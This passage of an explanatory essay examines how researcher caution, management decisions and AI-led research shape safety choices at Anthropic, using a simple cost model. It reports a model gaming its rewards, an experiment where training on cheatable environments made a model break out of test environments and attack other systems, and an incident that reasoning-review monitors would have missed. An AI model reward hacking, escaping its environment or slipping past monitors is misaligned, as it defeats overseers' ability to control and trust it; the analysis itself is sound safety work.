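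An engineer who switched to security work in April without permission would have been neglecting their own job. Once management made security their job, the 150 engineers no longer had to give up anything to do it. In the inequality m + n + r > c, the decision lowered c for all of them at once, without requiring any of them to care more about safety. The decision had limits, because Anthropic's security effort overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the incidents took place.

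It still matters how carefully individuals do the checks. In February, Anthropic noticed signs that a model was learning to game its rewards, and discarded three days of training. In a later experiment, it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models could cheat or already had. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, more so than before that training. The experiment used a high concentration of flawed tasks, so it doesn't measure how much harm the April freeze prevented. But it does suggest that the routine inspection that makes design B slow can affect how a model behaves.

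### When AI does the research

Researchers also have less influence if AI makes more of the decisions. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, so the figure doesn't mean Claude makes a quarter of the important design choices. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and no outsider has confirmed the figure.

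An AI system that can do a task can replace any researcher who refuses to do it. As these systems improve, q rises even for scarce experts, and a joint refusal harms the company less.

If a few people supervise most of the work, who they are also matters more. In the earlier example of a lab with 100 researchers, 30 of them cautious, a group of 10 chosen at random to make all the design decisions would have a 2% chance of including no cautious researchers. With a group of three, the chance would be 34%. In practice, managers would choose the decision-makers and might prefer people who ship quickly. Fewer employees would also be able to notice and report problems.

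Anthropic's policy addresses some of these dangers. It sets a threshold at the point where AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Beyond that threshold, it recommends that labs make a strong argument that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the technology to cause a catastrophe. It also warns that by then AI systems might produce much of the research behind a lab's risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence.

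On the opposite view, the remaining researchers matter more than ever. Someone who writes the instructions for a thousand automated experiments can require a full inspection in every one, whereas a researcher today may struggle to get one for a single model. AI could also do much of the extra work on design B. If it cut that work from three weeks to three days and lowered c from 5 to 2, the researcher in the original example, with m = 3 and n = 1, would choose B without any bonus or persuasion. But competitors would be working faster too, so a three-day delay might then be as great a disadvantage as a three-week delay was before.

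The few researchers who remain also need time to review what the AI systems are doing. A person who reviews 10 decisions in a 40-hour week has four hours for each. With 1,000 decisions, the reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each and must rely on automated monitors to pick out the ones that deserve attention. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the July incidents, those that block actions as they happen worked reliably. But monitors of another kind, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model had written that the systems under attack were only simulated.

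A lab could find out whether its researchers are gaining or losing influence by recording how often they examine AI systems' design choices, how often they reject them, and whether those rejections stand when they delay a release. If AI led more of the work each month and people rejected almost nothing, the designs might be good, or nobody might have had time to read them, so the lab would need to check a sample of the choices closely.
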